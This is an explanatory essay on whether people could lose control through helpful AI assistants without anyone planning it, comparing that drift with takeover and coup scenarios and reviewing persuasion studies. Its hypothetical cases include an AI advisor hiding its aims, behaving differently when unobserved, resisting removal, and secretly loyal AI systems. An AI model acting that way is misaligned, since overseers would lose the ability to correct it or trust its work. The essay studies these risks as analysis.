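# Gradual loss of human control through helpful AI products: can it happen without a single plan?

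## The question and the five steps a "yes" requires

Gradual loss of human control is a cumulative decline in people's ability to make or reverse the collective decisions that matter most to them. Most discussion of the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) has been about a powerful system seizing control from its makers. A smaller body of work is about whether people could lose control through products they choose because the products help them, without anyone intending it.

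A hypothetical transport ministry wants new trains. An official uses an AI assistant to draft the specification and summarise the bids. The suppliers use assistants to write those bids and set their prices. Citizens use assistants to get through the consultation paper and write their replies, and the ministry uses another to sort the replies into themes. Everyone gains something: the official clears a backlog, a small firm can afford to bid, and a night-shift nurse who would never have read ninety pages has her say. After some years the minister still signs the contracts, but software has framed each choice, drafted the case for every side and ranked the answers. The people involved would struggle to name a decision that one of them made, even though nobody in this example meant any harm.

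Assistants like these are cooperative-seeming products, meaning AI products that users experience as working with them and adopt for the benefits, whether or not the wider effects serve those users. The word "seeming" is there because a satisfied user cannot tell from her own use of a product whether its wider effects serve her. It does not imply deceit. The trains belong to planetary decision-making, which means all the consequential collective decisions of markets, states and cultures taken together. No single body makes these decisions, so none could give them up, or refuse to, on everyone's behalf.

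Alignment is the degree to which a system does what the people it serves want. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies the word both to AI systems and to societal systems such as economies and governments. It calls today's societal systems "fairly aligned", without claiming that they are just or satisfy everybody. The distinction matters because an AI system can be aligned with its user without making the societal system around it any better aligned. For example, an assistant that writes a more persuasive bid to supply trains to a ministry is well aligned with the supplier who pays for it. Once every supplier has such an assistant, the ministry receives more persuasive bids, but the trains on offer are quite possibly the same as before.

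### What "without a single plan" can mean

A plan here means an overall outcome that some person, group or AI system has in mind and acts to bring about. In the ministry example, the official and the software vendor have plans in the everyday sense, to finish by Friday and to double sales, but neither has a plan for who should govern. Writers who say that people lost control "without a single plan" could be denying any of three things, and they do not always say which.

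One is a human planner, meaning a government, company or clique that works towards a world in which people no longer decide. Taken literally, the condition that there is no such planner is hard to meet, since somebody may well hope for such a world. But the philosopher Tieffenbach argues in *Invisible-hand explanations* that people can aim at a social outcome and still be part of an unorganised process, provided they see their acts as adding up and not as something they do jointly. On that account, an engineer who buys an assistant partly in the hope of a fully automated economy does not make everyone else's purchases part of a coordinated plan. A practical test is to ask whether the outcome would still happen without the would-be planner.

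The phrase can also rule out an AI planner, meaning a system that itself pursues control. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes this case, in which people might lose control even if developers succeed in preventing AI systems from scheming or seeking power. A gradual loss of control can still involve AI planners, however. Eisenpress (2024), in *Gradual AI Disempowerment*, also describes a takeover with no dramatic moment, but he expects that an open-ended goal such as "increase sales" will lead an AI system to gather power, because power makes almost any goal easier to reach.

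Finally, there may be no coordination among AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues write of disempowerment "without any coordinated power-seeking", which, read strictly, does not rule out individual systems each seeking power for themselves. AI systems can also coordinate without aiming at control. Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, tells a story about companies that buy management software because those without it fall behind. The automated firms trade with one another faster and faster, until they form a "production web" that needs nothing from outside. Their software constantly makes deals, but no single human or machine causes the end result. Critch tells the story three times, changing whether managers or engineers lose their jobs first and whether banks adapt or drop out, and it ends the same way each time.

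The story is a good but imperfect example of drift without a plan. The firms' "true objectives" are opaque numerical parameters left over from training, so the drift comes partly from badly aligned software and only partly from competition. A "yes" is hardest to justify when people have only local aims, the AI systems do what their users ask, and the systems do not collude.

### Schelling's line of stars and zeros

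Large outcomes can arise without a single plan, at least in principle. The economist Schelling showed this in *Dynamic Models of Segregation* (1971) with a method that readers can repeat on paper. He set out 35 stars and 35 zeros in a random line and treated them as residents of a street. Each resident wants at least half of its eight nearest neighbours, four on either side, to be of its own kind. At the start, 26 of the 70 are dissatisfied. They take turns moving to the nearest spot that meets their demand, without considering what the others will do.

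Each move can make satisfied neighbours dissatisfied, and eight residents are newly dissatisfied after the first round. After a second round everybody is satisfied, and the line consists of six solid blocks of 6 to 16 members. On average, 81.5% of a resident's neighbours are of its own kind, and 30 of the 70 residents have no neighbour of the other kind. Each resident wanted only half its neighbours to be of its own kind, which alternating stars and zeros would have provided.

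Schelling then moved to a board of 13 rows and 16 columns, where he could vary the strength of the demand. If each counter requires about a third of its neighbours to be like itself, like neighbours end up outnumbering unlike ones by less than 1.5 to 1. If it requires half, the ratio is more than 4 to 1. The ratio rises steeply between demands of roughly 35% and 50% because the effects compound. A stronger demand leaves more counters short of it at the start, places each mover among more of its own kind, and causes more counters that had met the demand to fall short and move. So we can know that a mechanism exists and still know little about the size of its effect, which can depend sharply on the strength of the local preference.

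Another of his runs is closer to the case of AI products. Each counter needs three neighbours of its own kind in the eight surrounding squares, and it doesn't matter who fills the rest. Just over 75% of neighbours still end up alike. People who adopt an AI assistant are in a similar position, since they want help with a task and need not have an opinion about how much of the world's decision-making humans do overall.

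Schelling left organised discrimination and the separation of rich from poor out of his model, and he allowed that both might matter more as social concerns than the process he studied. *The Schelling Model* (2012), an online notebook entry, praises the model's beauty but denies that it has anything to do with how racial segregation arose in America. Likewise, even if people could lose control to AI without anyone planning it, that may not be how it happens, because a state or company could bring about that loss first by deliberately concentrating power.

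Philosophers call an account of this type an invisible-hand explanation. It treats a social pattern as the by-product of many separate acts, and it works only if a sound mechanism links those acts to the pattern. Schelling's mechanism is his rule for moving. Without such a rule, observing that millions of people use assistants and that the world has changed does not show that one caused the other. *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason* (Ullmann-Margalit, 1997) distinguishes aggregative explanations of how separate acts combine from evolutionary explanations of why some patterns survive. A case about AI needs both. It has to show how small changes in many decisions combine, and why organisations that keep people in charge would shrink or imitate the others. Neither kind of explanation makes the outcome desirable. Schelling remarks, for example, that depressions happen although nobody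 wants incomes in general to fall.

### The five steps

For AI products the mechanism has five parts.

1. Assistants change what users decide. If the official would have picked the same train without the AI summary, the assistant has saved her an afternoon and altered nothing else.

2. The changes add up instead of cancelling. An assistant that tilts one official towards cheap trains and another towards fast ones leaves the total roughly where it was. The total moves only under correlated influence, which pushes many people the same way because it has a common source. A handful of AI models underneath most assistants could be such a source, and variety among products and users would work against it.

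3. Institutions delegate because each one gains. Delegation means letting an AI system make a decision, or prepare it so fully that the human only approves. In the account from 80,000 Hours, the first leaders to rely on AI systems do not feel disempowered. They feel successful, and their competitors copy them. This step fails if keeping people in charge costs little, or pays.

4. Institutions then need people less. States need citizens who pay taxes and serve in armies, as Kulveit puts it in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, and companies need workers and customers. If that need is part of what makes institutions responsive, automation weakens it. Should elections and laws do the job on their own, or should human work stay valuable, the step is much less worrying.

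5. People fail to notice the shift or to reverse it. In Schelling's model a fully sorted area stays sorted, because somebody would have to move first and nobody will. A ministry whose staff no longer know how to buy trains unaided is in a similar bind. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, described the bind to CBS News: "There's no human you can point to who can fix it." Schelling also supplies a reason for hope, since whole societies do sometimes change a habit at once, as they do when daylight saving time begins.

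The conclusion is weaker if any step fails, but some failures matter more than others. If assistants had no net effect on what their users decide, the ministry could still delegate its purchasing to software, so a narrower worry would remain, based on delegation and the declining need for people. If delegation stayed rare, correlated influence could still change the decisions of people who were formally in charge. But if people notice the shift and can reverse it, they have not lost control, however much they have delegated. Eisenpress cites the flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms briefly erased a trillion dollars of stock market value, as an outcome that no one on Wall Street wanted. It is a fair example of automated systems producing something unplanned, but the crash was impossible to miss, and people might not notice a slow change in who decides.

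Because the argument needs all five steps, modest doubts about each one can add up to serious doubt about the whole. If each step had an 80% chance of holding and the steps were independent, the chance that all five hold would be 0.8⁵, or about one in three. These figures are only illustrative, and the steps are probably not independent. An institution that has delegated heavily may have fewer staff able to notice a problem, so a world that reaches the fourth step is more likely to reach the fifth.

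### Where the idea comes from

The worry is older than the products. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) listed among the threats to humanity a "whimper" called "evolution into oblivion". It also warned of a "good-story bias", which makes dramatic disasters seem more believable than dull ones because fiction is full of them. This bias is a reason to look again at dull scenarios, but it is not evidence for any of them. Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applied the idea of a whimper to machine learning and described a decline in which there might be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Critch's production web followed in 2021. Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) used the name "accumulative" for catastrophes that build up from smaller disruptions, and Eisenpress wrote his short popular version for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank,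 in the same year. In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues introduced the term "gradual disempowerment" and applied it to the economy, culture and the state together. By 2026 the idea had reached the general press. CBS News explained it through an imaginary hammer manufacturer who likes his workers but must replace them with robots once a rival does. It also quoted Jay Chooi, the founder of a company that measures robotics capabilities, who puts gradual disempowerment at the top of his list of concerns. 80,000 Hours, which wants more people to work on the problem, says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios are.

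## How gradual loss of control differs from takeover

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith counts an AI system as trying to take over the world, or taking part in a takeover, only if it actively chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead to takeover. He also assumes that the attempt makes sense from the system's point of view, so the system must see a realistic chance of success.

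The most important words in Carlsmith's condition are "partly because", which make it depend on a system's reasons. Suppose the assistant in the transport ministry can foresee that officials will forget how to write a specification if it keeps writing good ones for them, but it writes them anyway because the officials asked. It knowingly helps to cause a loss of human control, but that loss isn't one of its reasons for acting, so it isn't taking part in a takeover. Another assistant might write the same specifications precisely because the officials will forget, as a step towards running the ministry and then gaining control beyond it. That assistant meets Carlsmith's condition, but the two sets of documents could match word for word, so nobody can infer a system's reasons from the quality of its work.

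Carlsmith also lists what a system needs before it could meet the condition. It must be able to make plans and stick to them, and know enough about the world to find a route to power. It must care about outcomes far enough ahead for a takeover to be useful. A system whose only goal is to fetch a coffee within five minutes would gain nothing from taking power next year. Finally, the incentives must favour the attempt after the system weighs its chance of success, the consequences of failure, what it could get peacefully and any aversion it has to lying or doing harm. Carlsmith thinks developers will build many of these properties on purpose, since an assistant that can run a company needs most of them. He regards the long time horizon as a weak point in the classic arguments.

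Gradual loss of control does not require AI systems that try to take over. A program that only completes an official's sentences could weaken her ability to argue a case. A definition of takeover that requires this intent also leaves out people who use AI to take power for themselves, and it has little to do with systems that want slightly more freedom or computing power but don't want to rule. Carlsmith accepts that a takeover can begin with such modest wants, but he expects the AI systems to aim at takeover directly at some point. These limits are reasonable in a definition of takeover, but people would be wrong to treat the absence of a takeover as proof that they are in control. A regulator could check every product on the market and correctly find that none is trying to take over, while humans still lose control of decisions.

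### Other ways to draw the line

Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive catastrophes from accumulative ones. In her account, a decisive catastrophe is an abrupt, large event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. It starts with a single superintelligence that can reach everything at once, and it accelerates in one direction. An accumulative catastrophe starts with many ordinary systems that each cause local trouble. They damage particular clusters of institutions, and the damage spreads along the links between them. It builds slowly, with partial recoveries, as society loses its ability to correct itself. The final collapse comes only when some trigger hits the weakened society.

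Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, forged media have made public debate almost impossible, and surveillance has eroded trust. Then an orchestrated, AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash during the blackouts, riots follow, regional conflicts grow into wars, and no government can organise a response.

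This scenario develops gradually but ends suddenly, and somebody presumably planned the cyberattack. Kasirzadeh's variable is also resilience, meaning how well society absorbs a shock, rather than who makes the decisions. People could make every decision in a society so brittle that one blackout would destroy it. A very resilient society could also have software that kept the power on and prices steady while nobody was able to change its course. A gradual loss of control therefore need not end in a collapse, so people living through one might never get that warning.

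The first edition of the International AI Safety Report, a scientific assessment backed by some thirty governments, was published in January 2025 and drew a distinction close to the one between takeover and gradual loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, for example by hiding what they do or resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people gradually hand over important decisions and stop supervising, because the systems are too fast or opaque to follow or because people trust them. According to *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the German technology news site heise, the 2026 edition lists threats to human autonomy among the systemic risks, alongside effects on the job market, and links the danger of losing control to autonomous systems that make it hard for people to step in. Gradual loss of control belongs under both headings, so each group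 of specialists can easily leave it to the other.

The definition of "loss of control" has legal consequences. California's Senate Bill 53 and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act both require developers to assess and reduce loss-of-control risks, but the term has no settled definition. If it covers only systems that resist their operators, a developer whose product never does so has no such risk to report. Even a wider definition would bind only the developer, not organizations that rely on the product, such as a ministry that has stopped hiring analysts.

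Christiano's *What failure looks like* has two parts that roughly match the difference between drift and takeover. The first is about goals that are easy to measure. Trial and error can show what will persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but helping Bob work out whether Alice would build the kind of society he wants is much harder, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. Machine learning widens the gap in difficulty between these two kinds of task. Police forces get better at lowering reported crime, companies at raising profit, and legislators at appearing to help. These systems are capable and active, and Christiano writes of millions of optimisers pursuing simple goals, but none of them has to seek power.

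In the second part of Christiano's account, some systems do seek influence. Training searches through a vast number of possible behaviors and keeps those that score well. A system that seeks influence will also score well, since doing the job is a good way to get influence. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would find such a system. He also says there is no clean line between a system whose measured goal has drifted away from what people wanted and one that was never pursuing the measured goal. A definition that relies on reasons, as Carlsmith's does, will therefore be hard to apply in the cases where it matters.

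Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, describes each risk along seven dimensions, which separate several things that the word "takeover" combines. They include intent, the entity behind the risk (people, AI or both) and whether one agent or many are involved. Sudden loss of control comes from one competent AI agent. Its intent is listed as variable, because an agent that plans well enough can cause a catastrophe whatever its intent. Gradual loss of control is unintentional and comes from many agents, so nobody can trace the harm to a single agent. But speed is not one of the seven dimensions, even though the two risks are named for it, and the scheme has no category for an AI system that gains control slowly and on purpose.

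### Speed and intent

Loss of human control can differ in speed (fast or gradual) and in intent (planned or unplanned). Either can vary without the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Sudden | Gradual |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | Military robots pass every security test. One night they obey the general to whom their makers had secretly made them loyal. | An AI system that wants control gives ministries excellent advice for fifteen years. It hides its aims, and its role grows a little each time they renew the contract. |
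| Unplanned | Trading and payment programs react to one another's errors. Banks seize up within an hour, and nobody on the staff remembers how to run them by hand. | Ministries, bidders and citizens adopt assistants that save them work, until they can no longer name a decision that a person made. |

A human can also plan a takeover. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, explains how a small group or even one person could use AI to seize a state. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, all of whom could refuse to cooperate. AI systems that replace those people could be loyal to a single leader, openly or secretly. In one of the report's scenarios, the head of an AI company replaces his staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation then does the same for its successor,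 until loyal systems control weapons and no other human knows about their loyalty.

Better alignment does not protect against this, because the plotter needs a system that does exactly what its master wants. The AI systems need no goals of their own, so a regulator who looked only for power-seeking AI would miss the plot. The plan could also be slow. A company head who spent ten years carrying it out through successive generations of loyal systems would still belong in the right-hand column, beside the patient AI.

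How quickly people lose control depends on which stretch of time one measures. Chin's parallel for sudden loss of control is the coup in Chile in September 1973, which removed a president whose coalition had raised its share of the vote to 44% only six months earlier. The conspirators' covert preparation took longer than the coup. Chin's parallel for gradual loss of control is the flash crash of 2010, which was over in half an hour, although the move to automated trading that made it possible had taken years. The bank failure in the table also seems sudden, but the staff had lost the skill of running a bank by hand long before. If control means being able to make a decision or reverse it, people lose control on the last day they could have reversed the decision, which may be years before anything dramatic happens.

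Of the four combinations, the two gradual ones are the hardest to tell apart. According to *What failure looks like*, systems that seek influence would at first gain it mostly by being useful and looking harmless. They would earn money for their owners, help people feel happy, and make sensible policy recommendations so that more people consulted them. A harmless assistant does all of that too, so someone could use a cooperative-seeming product for years without knowing which of the two cases they were in.

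### Four tests on one invented case

In a hypothetical country, 14 of the 17 ministries take advice from the same AI assistant. It summarises the evidence, drafts the options and recommends one of them. Ministers reject about one in three recommendations in the first year, but only one in twenty by the eighth. By then the ministries have laid off half their analysts. An auditor notices that the options ministers choose tend to move public work onto systems the assistant helps to run.

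She can think of three explanations. Perhaps nobody planned it. The advice usually turned out well, so ministers stopped arguing, and digital projects kept being chosen because their results are easy to measure. Or the assistant planned it, favouring options that widen its role because it predicts they will give it control. Or a person planned it, perhaps the supplier's owner or somebody in the prime minister's office, by having engineers shape the assistant's advice to serve that person's ends. All three would produce the same fall in rejected recommendations, so she can't use it to tell which is right.

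Four tests could help distinguish gradual loss of control from takeover, because the two explanations imply different results on each. The tests are whether anyone chooses steps because they lead to control (intent), whether anyone tries to hide what is happening (concealment), whether people can reverse the decisions and what obstacles they face if they try (reversibility), and whether the outcome would persist if any one actor were replaced by another (replacement).

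| | Nobody planned it | The assistant planned it | A person planned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | The advice follows the merits, as the ministries measure them. | The advice leans towards options that keep or widen the assistant's role. | The advice leans towards whatever serves that person. |
| Concealment | The records are complete, and nobody has read them. | The assistant behaves differently when it believes that nobody is watching. | A few people know of instructions that the others have never seen. |
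| Reversibility | A ministry that gives up the assistant has delays and worse advice. | The assistant also obstructs the attempt. | The planner also obstructs it, through contracts, favours or threats. |
| Replacement | The pattern returns with a new supplier and new ministers. | The pattern ends when the assistant goes, unless it has prepared for that. | The pattern ends when that person goes. |

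To test intent, the auditor needs decisions in which the best option goes against the interests of the assistant or its supplier. She could invent some in which the option with the best measured results would also shrink the assistant's role, and others in which it would lose the supplier money. An assistant that chooses the best option every time is probably not steering decisions to favour itself or the supplier. But a system that recognises the test can behave well until it ends. As Christiano points out about selection, if people give more influence to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get influence. A clean result is therefore weak evidence unless the assistant couldn't tell the invented decisions from its ordinary work.

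A bad result also needs careful interpretation, because it may not reflect a plan. An assistant that learned from eight years of successful digital projects may prefer digital projects out of habit, and that alone would widen its role. The auditor would have more reason to suspect a plan if the preference changed with the circumstances, for example if it grew when a decision threatened the assistant's position and vanished when nothing was at stake for it.

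A concealed plot is different from a drift that people fail to notice. If a country has simply drifted, anyone who asks can find out how the advice came about, but nobody asks. To detect hidden loyalties, Forethought recommends auditing the AI models, their training data and the code that trained them. The old method of waiting for a plotter to talk works less well when AI systems do the plotters' work, because fewer people know about the plot. But a supplier with nothing to hide may still refuse to show an auditor its code, because the auditor might later work for a rival.

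The third test requires an experiment, such as removing the assistant from the fisheries ministry for six months. A backlog and some bad quota decisions would fit all three explanations. An obstacle that arose in response to the removal would distinguish a plan from the other two, for example if copies of the assistant in other ministries started advising against the trial, or if the files that the fisheries staff need turned out to be unusable. Pressure from the company would be weak evidence of a plan, because suppliers lobby to keep contracts anyway.

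An off switch can make something seem more reversible than it is. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* recalls that when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes in his honour. Critics replied that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and put lives at risk, so the country settled for a minute in which people could dim their lights if they wished. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to agree to stop building more powerful AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that people can't rely on switching things off later, but the example is fair. Reversibility is a better guide to how serious a loss of control is than to what caused it, and a gradual loss that is too expensive or dangerous to undo might be worse than a plot that a court could stop.

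Critch's replacement test detects what he calls "robust agent-agnostic processes". Such a process is robust because it recovers from disturbances, and agent-agnostic because it doesn't depend on who carries it out. His story of the production web passes the test, since it ends the same way regardless of whose jobs are lost first. In the ministries' case, the government could test the assistant's role by changing supplier. If ministers once again reject only one recommendation in twenty after a few years, the old assistant was probably not the cause. The government would still have to change the other actors in turn, because a schemer in the prime minister's office could stay in place through any number of supplier changes.

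Swapping one assistant for another can be a misleading test. A rival company's assistant is barely a replacement if it runs on the same underlying AI model. A conspiracy with many members can survive the loss of any one of them, and an unplanned process can depend on a single actor if only one supplier can do the work. The government also can't rerun the eight years with everything else held constant. Better evidence might come from other countries. If four countries with unrelated assistants, owners and governments all showed the same fall in rejected recommendations, a common incentive would be a much more likely explanation than a separate plot in each. This evidence is also the easiest to collect, and it doesn't require cooperation from anyone who might be hiding something.

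The country's response should depend on which explanation is right. An audit that found and removed a scheming assistant would solve the problem if the assistant had planned it, but would achieve almost nothing if nobody had. Kasirzadeh recommends central control for decisive risks, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation treaties, and a network of monitors in different sectors for accumulative ones. Chin would guard against sudden loss of control mainly while developers are building the systems, but expects most of the work on gradual loss to come later, as society adopts AI, because people want the capable systems that begin the process. If the invented country lost control gradually, its ministers need a reason to keep challenging good advice, and inspecting the software won't give them one.

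### When an unplanned handover comes first

The three explanations can also be true one after another. Carlsmith points out that the classic case for expecting a takeover relies heavily on AI systems being able to take over very easily, by many routes and with a high chance of success. If success is less certain, a system has to consider what happens to it if it fails. If there are only a few routes, and each involves hacking or lying, even an imperfect aversion to hacking and lying might stop it. An unplanned handover removes many of these obstacles. A system that already runs the payments and the power grid doesn't have to break into either, and it may not have to lie to anybody. So after enough delegation, a system with mild ambitions and some scruples might take over, which only a ruthless system would have tried before.

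MIRI's essay, which gives one author's opinion rather than the whole institute's, takes an extreme position on this. Its author argues that the system powerful enough to threaten everybody will almost certainly be the best one available, and people plug the best available system into everything. They will therefore hand over control willingly, and the system won't need to seize it. Removing the AI would also be hard to defend. If a hospital saves two hundred lives a week with AI where it used to save a hundred, removing the AI looks like killing a hundred patients a week.

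The essay's argument does not fully support its title, though. The author assumes that the systems will come to have goals incompatible with human survival and will use their position to pursue them. That is a takeover by Carlsmith's condition, even though nobody has to seize anything by force. The argument is also strongest if one system is best at nearly everything. The author concedes that the market could remain divided among rival systems, and in that case no single system would end up running the whole economy.

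*What failure looks like* attributes the change from drift to takeover to people losing the ability to recover from a mass failure of automated systems. As long as people could recover, influence-seeking systems do better by behaving. Once people couldn't, the same systems have more to gain from the influence they would hold after a catastrophe. Christiano expects this change to come during a period of weakness, such as a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also describes a version without a catastrophe, in which military leaders issue an order and find that it is ignored. They try to respond, but their response depends on the same systems. He adds that such a bloodless revolution could even be legal.

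People can also exploit an unplanned handover. Leaders have everyday reasons to want obedient AI systems, even with no thought of a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a country threatened by a rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The makers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which should win when the two conflict. Nobody has plotted anything yet, but this carelessness leaves an opening for a later head of state. The report suggests that some leaders would contemplate seizing power only if they had a clear opportunity, which is a reason to prevent such opportunities as well as to watch for people already seeking power. A coup that relied on AI systems that only pretended to be loyal could succeed for a time, until those systems took power for themselves.

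One way to sort these cases is by whether people could still have taken back control of their decisions the day before the plan began. If the invented country's ministries could have managed without their assistant at that point, the plotter caused the loss of control. Otherwise, people had already lost control, and the plotter only took advantage of that. The number of people or systems in a position to do so also matters, because stopping one ambitious general achieves little if twenty others could give the same order to the same robots.

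Mixed cases, where gradual loss of control prepares the way for an AI takeover, are a reason to worry about that loss, but they shouldn't make the argument for worrying look stronger than it is. Someone who worries only for this reason still has to show that some system will plan ahead, want something that power would bring, and judge a takeover attempt worthwhile. Gradual loss of control makes it more likely that a system would judge the attempt worthwhile, but it has little effect on whether the system plans ahead or wants what power would bring.

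### Is a peaceful, lawful gain of power bad in itself?

Matthew Barnett, who has debated the question online with Carlsmith's readers and others, thinks that a violent takeover is unlikely. Power usually ends up spread among many holders, he argues, and it is rare for any one of them to have more than about 80% of it. War is wasteful and risky, so even a strong party normally does better by trading. He put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover in the next fifty years at perhaps 10%. What he expects instead is that AI systems with different aims will trade and compromise under laws that descend from ours. Humans would keep their legal rights and might be rich, while having little power compared with the AI systems around them. (The literature calls this relative disempowerment, as opposed to the absolute kind, in which people can't secure even basic needs.)

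Barnett then argues that it would not be very bad in itself if AI systems came to own almost everything by outcompeting humans lawfully and fairly. He imagines silicon robots that behave exactly as people do, feel joy and pain exactly as people do, and gradually earn most of the world's wealth. Since we let humans grow rich by lawful means, he sees no good reason to object when the robots do so. He asks anyone who fears a peaceful takeover to name the morally relevant difference between these robots and the AI systems they have in mind. He accepts that there could be one, since a future full of busy machines that experience nothing might be worthless, but he doesn't think that outcome is the most likely.

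Several of Barnett's critics doubt that the peace would last. One observed that those who hold the weapons have often taken what others owned. Another pointed out that Spain was able to conquer the New World while quarrelling with England, so rivalry among AI systems may not protect humans. Barnett replied that the colonisers and the people they conquered had separate legal systems, whereas AI systems would develop within ours.

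Barnett agreed that an objection about timing raised a real problem and was stronger than the arguments he had set out to answer. If AI systems came to own over 95% of all capital within a few years and had no vote, human governments would be strongly tempted to confiscate it, and the AI systems would know that. Giving them votes would probably mean abandoning one person, one vote. Either way, the transition would be dangerous. Barnett was more optimistic, though, that existing institutions could adapt enough.

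Another critic accepted the point about the robots but was still worried. If an oracle told us that the babies in a certain nursery would grow up to be extremely influential, the critic suggested, we would be right to take unusual care over their upbringing, and this would not insult the babies. Makers have duties to the world into which they release their creations, whatever rights those creations may also have. The two sides are closer than the word "takeover" suggests, because this critic also thought that a world run largely by AI could well be a good one.

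The thought experiment does show that objecting to the winners merely because they are artificial would be prejudice. It shows less about real AI systems, because it assumes that the robots feel what we feel, and nobody knows whether any AI system does. It also doesn't show that losing influence is harmless to the losers. The citizens of a small country could reasonably mind if foreigners lawfully bought all its land and newspapers, even if they considered the foreigners their equals.

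Barnett's argument is even weaker when applied to an unplanned loss of control through helpful products. His AI systems own property and have interests of their own, and his case rests on respecting them as we respect other people. If nobody planned its rise, the ministries' assistant owns nothing and may want nothing. When the minister stops deciding, nobody with a claim to respect takes over from her, so a person could agree with everything Barnett says about the robots and still regret the change.

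## How a helpful assistant changes what its user decides

The night-shift nurse in the ministry example takes a late train to work, and the consultation paper proposes replacing it with a bus. Twenty minutes before her shift, she pastes the paper into her assistant and types, "They want to scrap my train. Is this as bad as it looks?" By the time her shift starts, she has submitted a reply opposing the plan. The assistant could have changed that reply at five points.

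The assistant starts by describing the plan. It could call the plan a cut in service, a saving for taxpayers or a way to keep some night transport running, and each description could be accurate. Whichever she reads first will probably affect what she compares the bus with. The assistant then lists what she could say to the ministry. If the list contains only "support" and "oppose", she may never think of asking for a later bus. Next, it recommends an option. It also has to respond to the suspicion in her question, and the easiest response is to agree with her. Finally, it drafts her reply, which may sound angrier than she is.

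The description and the list of options matter because they come before she thinks she is choosing anything. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, argues that AI systems can make some futures look realistic or responsible while others go unnoticed. A person can then have plenty of options without having had any part in forming them. Following Ullmann-Margalit, Ji distinguishes opting for a future, which means facing it as one's own decision, from drifting into it through inertia or procedure. A ranked list can make drifting feel like opting. Ji writes about large decisions, such as choosing a career, and the argument is philosophical, with no measurements, so how often an assistant's framing changes a decision is an open question. The ministry's paper also framed the plan and limited the options, and a good assistant might have added more.

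An AI system that drafts text for someone can change what she does without changing what she thinks. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) imagine a person who knows that a local forest is valuable and wants to protect it, but is short of time and has an AI system write her public comment. If the comment misstates her position, her beliefs and values are intact and only her action has gone wrong. Sharma and colleagues also describe a 2023 study in which Jakesch and others had people write with an opinionated language model, and the opinions in the finished texts shifted.

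### What AI systems can do when someone tells them to persuade

Experiments on persuasion bear most directly on the recommendation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four such experiments, with 6,923 participants. Many of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI system or a human who argued for the proposal, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

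| Persuader | Average shift towards the proposal, in points |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI systems | about 13 |

The researchers tried to give the human debaters every advantage. The 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. For the second experiment, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and studied what it would have said in their place. They then used more facts and wrote longer messages, but their results improved too little to distinguish from chance. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal,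 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. An unrestricted AI conversation contained about 37 checkable claims, and a restricted one about 12. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion very well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at spotting falsehoods, since the share of false claims had almost no relation to whether they thought their partner had made things up. The nurse has twenty minutes and a long, fluent answer to judge, so she is unlikely to do better.

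Persuasion also changed how much money people gave. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation with an AI system or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with an unrelated chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the effect on opinion later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later. A lasting change of mind therefore seems to need more than one conversation. But many decisions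 take effect at once, and the nurse can't withdraw her reply in the spring if she has changed her mind about the bus.

These experiments measure what AI systems can do when instructed to argue for a position. The nurse's assistant may have no such instruction. The participants were also paid to have a long conversation with a stranger, and people outside a study might stop reading after the first paragraph.

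### Hidden goals and manipulative tactics

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study that put people in situations more like a request for help. The study tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model on 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some learned about a public policy. Others thought they were trying out an investment platform, where they chose between two invented funds, or a health advice platform, where they chose between two invented food supplements.

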